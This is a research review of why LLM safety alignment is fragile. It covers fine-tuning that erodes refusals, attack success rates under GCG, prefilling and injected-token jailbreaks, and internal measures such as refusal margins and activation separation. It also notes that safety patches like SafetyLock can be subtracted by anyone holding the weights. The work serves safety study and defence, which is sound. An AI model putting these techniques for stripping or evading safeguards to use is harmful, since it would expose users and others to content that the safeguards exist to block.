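Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a harmful request from routing, the computation that turns this recognition into a refusal. Frank studies routing through political censorship in Chinese models, and argues that safety evaluations miss it because they mostly check whether a model represents dangerous concepts and whether it refuses.

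Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, use the same idea to explain why harmless fine-tuning damages safety. They took the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave some copies extra safety training, and fine-tuned all of them on 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The attack success rates on HEx-PHI were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 100 harmless examples |
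|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, original chat version | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 with 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 with 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, original chat version | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 with 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 with 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 67.5% |

The copies with 256 extra examples started out safer than the original models but ended up less safe. The same happened with a second harmless dataset, Dolly. With 10,000 extra examples, the models did better than the originals in three of the four comparisons. These results add to the mixed evidence on whether more safety training makes safety last longer.

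To see what had changed, Guo and colleagues decoded the activations after each layer of the Llama model with 10,000 extra examples, as if that layer were the last. This gave them a margin at each layer:

margin = highest score of any refusal token − highest score of any compliance token

Before the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score exceeded the compliance score in the late layers, so the model refused. Afterwards, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. The researchers conclude that the model still recognised that the request was harmful but no longer acted on that recognition.

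Their evidence for where the failure occurs is weaker than it looks. They copied activations from the model before fine-tuning into the model after fine-tuning, one layer at a time, at the position that predicts the first token of the response. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original margin. But the model calculates its next-token probabilities directly from that activation, so copying it was almost certain to restore the margin. The effect at earlier layers is more informative because it grew with depth, which suggests that much of the damage happens late in the network.

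Guo and colleagues also measured curvature, or how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to changes in the weights. Safety training lowered it by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers, and the harmless fine-tuning then raised it elevenfold in part of the final layer. They interpret this as a disruption of routing. But their measure uses the gradient of the probability of a fixed refusal, which is close to zero when a model is almost certain to refuse. The curvature may therefore have fallen because safety training made the model more certain to refuse, and risen because fine-tuning made it less certain. Either way, low curvature before fine-tuning didn't mean that the model was hard to change.

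The damage was easy to repair. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. In the Llama model trained on 10,000 extra safety examples, starting the response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety training had survived inside the model. The effect of the phrase is weak evidence, because Qi and colleagues found that similar openings also make pretrained models refuse. The recovery from ten examples is better evidence, but a model without safety training might also learn to refuse from very few examples, and the study didn't test one.

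### How a small change can produce a large divergence

These studies suggest how output divergence could be large even when safety depends on very little. Suppose that after a harmful opening the base model has a 1% chance of turning to a refusal. Safety training then adds a single internal connection that raises the log-odds of refusal by 10 whenever the model detects harm. The chance of refusal becomes 99.6%, and the divergence at that position is

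0.996 · ln(0.996/0.01) + 0.004 · ln(0.004/0.99) ≈ 4.56 nats

But deleting the one connection returns the chance of refusal to 1% and the divergence to zero.

Now suppose training spreads the same change over 1,000 connections, each adding 0.01 to the log-odds. The outputs and divergence are the same, but deleting any one connection makes almost no difference. An attacker would have to find and remove several hundred. These models can't be distinguished by their divergence, although one is much easier to break by pruning.

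Spreading a change across more connections doesn't necessarily protect it better against fine-tuning. Suppose two models have the same 1,000 connections and differ only in the strength of each one. In this simple case, gradient training adjusts all the connections together and shifts the log-odds at the same speed in both models. The number of connections that hold the safety behaviour therefore affects how easily an attacker can prune it away, but not how quickly training removes it.

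How easily safety training can be removed also depends on how the attacker fine-tunes the model. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the original Llama chat model on 100 harmless examples, the success rate of attacks on it rose to 75.4%. When they used LoRA with the same number of examples, the rate was only 2.4%, though it reached 44.8% with 5,000 examples. The starting model had the same divergence from its pretrained version in all three cases, so divergence alone could not have predicted the different results.

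Full fine-tuning also did more general damage than LoRA. The Llama model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0% with full fine-tuning on 100 examples, but only to 68.2% with LoRA. The collapse in safety therefore reflects both how damaging the training was and how fragile refusal is.

### Separation between safe and harmful prompts

If output divergence misses much of what happens inside a model, an internal measure might predict robustness better. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed candidate, the distance between a model's activations on safe prompts and its activations on harmful ones.

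Haldar and colleagues show that preference methods such as DPO implicitly estimate how far the distribution of preferred responses lies from that of rejected ones. Both distributions come from the training data. The theory therefore doesn't concern distance from the pretrained model, though the paper's title could suggest that it supports that distance as a measure of safety. According to their theory, this training makes a model sort prompts by whether they are safe, which pushes the activations for safe and unsafe prompts apart.

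They measure the separation with the Bhattacharyya distance, which depends on how much two distributions overlap:

D(P, Q) = −ln Σ √( P(x) · Q(x) )

For continuous quantities such as activations, an integral replaces the sum. The distance is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as the overlap shrinks. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart, it equals d²/8, so a distance of 2 means the centres are 4 standard deviations apart.

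Haldar and colleagues report that greater separation goes with lower attack success, and in their abstract they call separation a statistically significant indicator of safety. A later study, *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026), provides data for checking this. The researchers trained 22 versions of Qwen2.5-7B with different methods and measured each one's separation and resistance to attack. The pretrained model had a separation of 2.48, while the trained versions ranged from 4.02 to 18.04.

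Across the 22 versions, the correlation between separation and attack success is −0.78 for GCG attacks and −0.75 for SALAD, a broad safety benchmark. Separation accounts for roughly 60% of the variation in GCG success. The correlation with GCG success also appears within each type of training. It is −0.84 among the 15 versions that learned from preference data and −0.67 among the seven trained only on a reward model's scores, though seven is too few for a reliable estimate.

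This is better predictive evidence than anyone has published for divergence from the pretrained model. Even so, versions with almost the same separation could differ greatly:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Separation | GCG success | SALAD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scores, Pearson loss | 6.31 | 1.5% | 17.0% |
| Reward scores, Hellinger loss | 6.44 | 30.2% | 70.4% |
| Mixed, Jensen–Shannon loss | 12.13 | 14.1% | 48.8% |
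| Mixed, Pearson loss | 12.48 | 0.0% | 14.7% |
| Preference data, Pearson loss | 17.33 | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Mixed, total variation loss | 18.04 | 3.4% | 30.0% |

Here "mixed" means a combination of preference data and reward scores, and each loss is named after the divergence it is based on. The three versions trained with the Pearson loss had separations of 6.31, 12.48 and 17.33, but GCG succeeded on at most 1.5% of requests to any of them. For these models, the training loss would have been more useful than the separation for predicting GCG's success rate.

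All 22 versions also come from one pretrained model, so the correlation may not hold across model families. A separation of 10 could mean something different in Llama than in Qwen, because the models' activations have different shapes and their pretrained versions may start with different separation values. The study also includes versions of a smaller Qwen model, but reports only their summary scores. These can't serve as an independent check, because the overall robustness score is an average that includes separation.

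### Attacks that internal signals miss

Haldar and colleagues measured the separation between ordinary safe and harmful prompts, but a successful attack may change how the model represents a request. Jain, Lubana and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks of their artificial model produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, and stronger types of attack produced a closer resemblance. The safety change ΔW had little effect in these cases. A model could therefore separate ordinary prompts well and still treat a disguised harmful request as safe.

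Output divergence has a similar weakness because it may be high on ordinary harmful requests but low on disguised ones.

A measure taken on the prompt also can't account for what happens after the response begins. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) compared four defences and an undefended baseline on seven chat models and five kinds of attack. One defence, AlphaSteer, checks the model's activations on the request and steers them towards refusal when the request looks harmful. It stopped every GCG and AutoDAN attack, but prefilling still succeeded 50% of the time. Mitra proposes checking activations during the response as well.

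For the same reason, separation between prompts is unlikely to predict resistance to prefilling. Its value is fixed before the attacker adds anything to the response, so it is the same whether the prefill is five tokens long or five hundred. Output divergence late in the response is at least measured on text where a harmful response has already begun.

Signals taken later in the response may not solve the problem either. In *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, Park and Kim (2026) studied attacks that inject tokens partway through a response. They found that how closely a model's activations agreed with its refusal directions did not predict how well it resisted the injected tokens. According to PulseAugur, a site that summarises new AI papers, they propose simulating such disturbances during training. The proposal fits Lyu and colleagues' results on random insertion, where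 training models to recover from interruptions protected them better than training them to recover from harmful openings.

This finding doesn't contradict the evidence that refusal directions cause refusal. Adding such a direction to a model's activations can make it refuse, but tokens injected by an attacker may change the activations that follow. If they do, the strength of the refusal signal before the injection is a poor predictor of what the model will do afterwards.

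Fine-tuning can also make a model's behaviour much worse while leaving an internal signal almost unchanged, so a small change in that signal doesn't show that safety was barely affected. In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) report a KL divergence below 0.00001 between a model before and after fine-tuning. Models they fine-tuned on toxic data answered about 60% of harmful requests.

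The figure compares activations, not output probabilities. Zhu and colleagues ran safe and unsafe responses through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned versions of it, and recorded the activations of a single attention head, a small component that combines information from different tokens. They chose this head because its activations distinguished safe responses from unsafe ones especially well. The figure shows how far the head's activations in the fine-tuned versions diverge from those in the original chat model. The comparison doesn't include the pretrained model, although the researchers sometimes call the chat model the "base".

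The result shows that the head responded to safe and unsafe text much as before. The model could still fail to write safe text if the damage lies in a part that uses the head's signal, which would fit Guo and colleagues' account that recognition survives but routing fails. But one head is not enough evidence that recognition survived throughout the model, especially since the researchers selected it for its sensitivity to safety.

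Zhu and colleagues used the surviving signal to repair fine-tuned models, although its stability did not indicate that the models needed repair. Their method, SafetyLock, calculates the average difference between activations on safe and unsafe responses in the 24 most sensitive heads of the original Llama model. It then adds a multiple of this difference to the same heads in a fine-tuned model. The models fine-tuned on toxic data answered about 60% of harmful requests before this change and below 1% after it.

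### Output and internal measures on the same tests

An internal measure of robustness should meet the same three conditions as divergence from the pretrained model.

| Test | Divergence from the pretrained model | Internal measures |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts attack success on new models | Low late divergence goes with weakness to prefilling in a few models | Separation correlates with GCG success at −0.78 in versions of one model; agreement with refusal directions doesn't predict resistance to injected tokens |
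| Doesn't rise for unrelated reasons | Rises with changes in format and style | Separation may rise whenever a model treats two groups of prompts differently |
| Raising it makes a model more robust | Late divergence rose in robust models, but along with recovery training | Adding refusal directions causes refusal; nobody has raised separation by itself |

Separation has predicted robustness best, but researchers have mostly tested it on attacks that change the prompt, and late divergence on prefilling. Each measure could therefore be useful only for the kind of attack it was tested on. Robustness to the two kinds can differ. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, representation rerouting was the best defence against GCG and multi-turn attacks on Llama 3 but the worst against prefilling.

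Searches found no study that measures both divergence from the pretrained model and an internal signal on the same models, and compares how well each predicts the success of the same attacks. The 22 versions of Qwen2.5-7B would be a good place to start, because they share a public pretrained model and already have separation scores and GCG results. Researchers would need to add a divergence profile and a prefilling test for each version. They could then check whether late divergence improves on predictions based on separation, and repeat the comparison on versions of a Llama or Gemma model.

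Like KL divergence, separation can increase for reasons unrelated to safety. It measures how differently a model represents harmful and harmless prompts, but not how the model responds to them. A model trained to help with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones could separate the two groups just as well as a safe model, as could one trained to answer harmful requests in French and harmless ones in English. An unaligned control trained in either way would show how much separation can rise without any gain in safety.

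Guo and colleagues' margin is more specific, because it compares refusal with compliance and its sign shows which one the model favors. However, it covers only the first token of the response and depends on which tokens the researchers count as refusals. A model that opens with "I'm sorry" and then gives harmful instructions would still have a positive margin.

The causal evidence is stronger for internal signals than for output divergence. Removing a refusal direction stops refusal, adding it produces refusal, and SafetyLock's adjustments make damaged models safer. Jain, Lubana and colleagues also made a model more resistant to jailbreaks by enlarging the weight change from its safety training. But these experiments alter the refusal mechanism directly, so they don't show that greater separation makes models more robust. A training method could improve separation and robustness independently.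 An attacker who has the weights can also reverse an internal change that makes a model safer. For example, SafetyLock's adjustment can be stored as a fixed addition to some of the model's weights, which anyone with a copy of the model can subtract.
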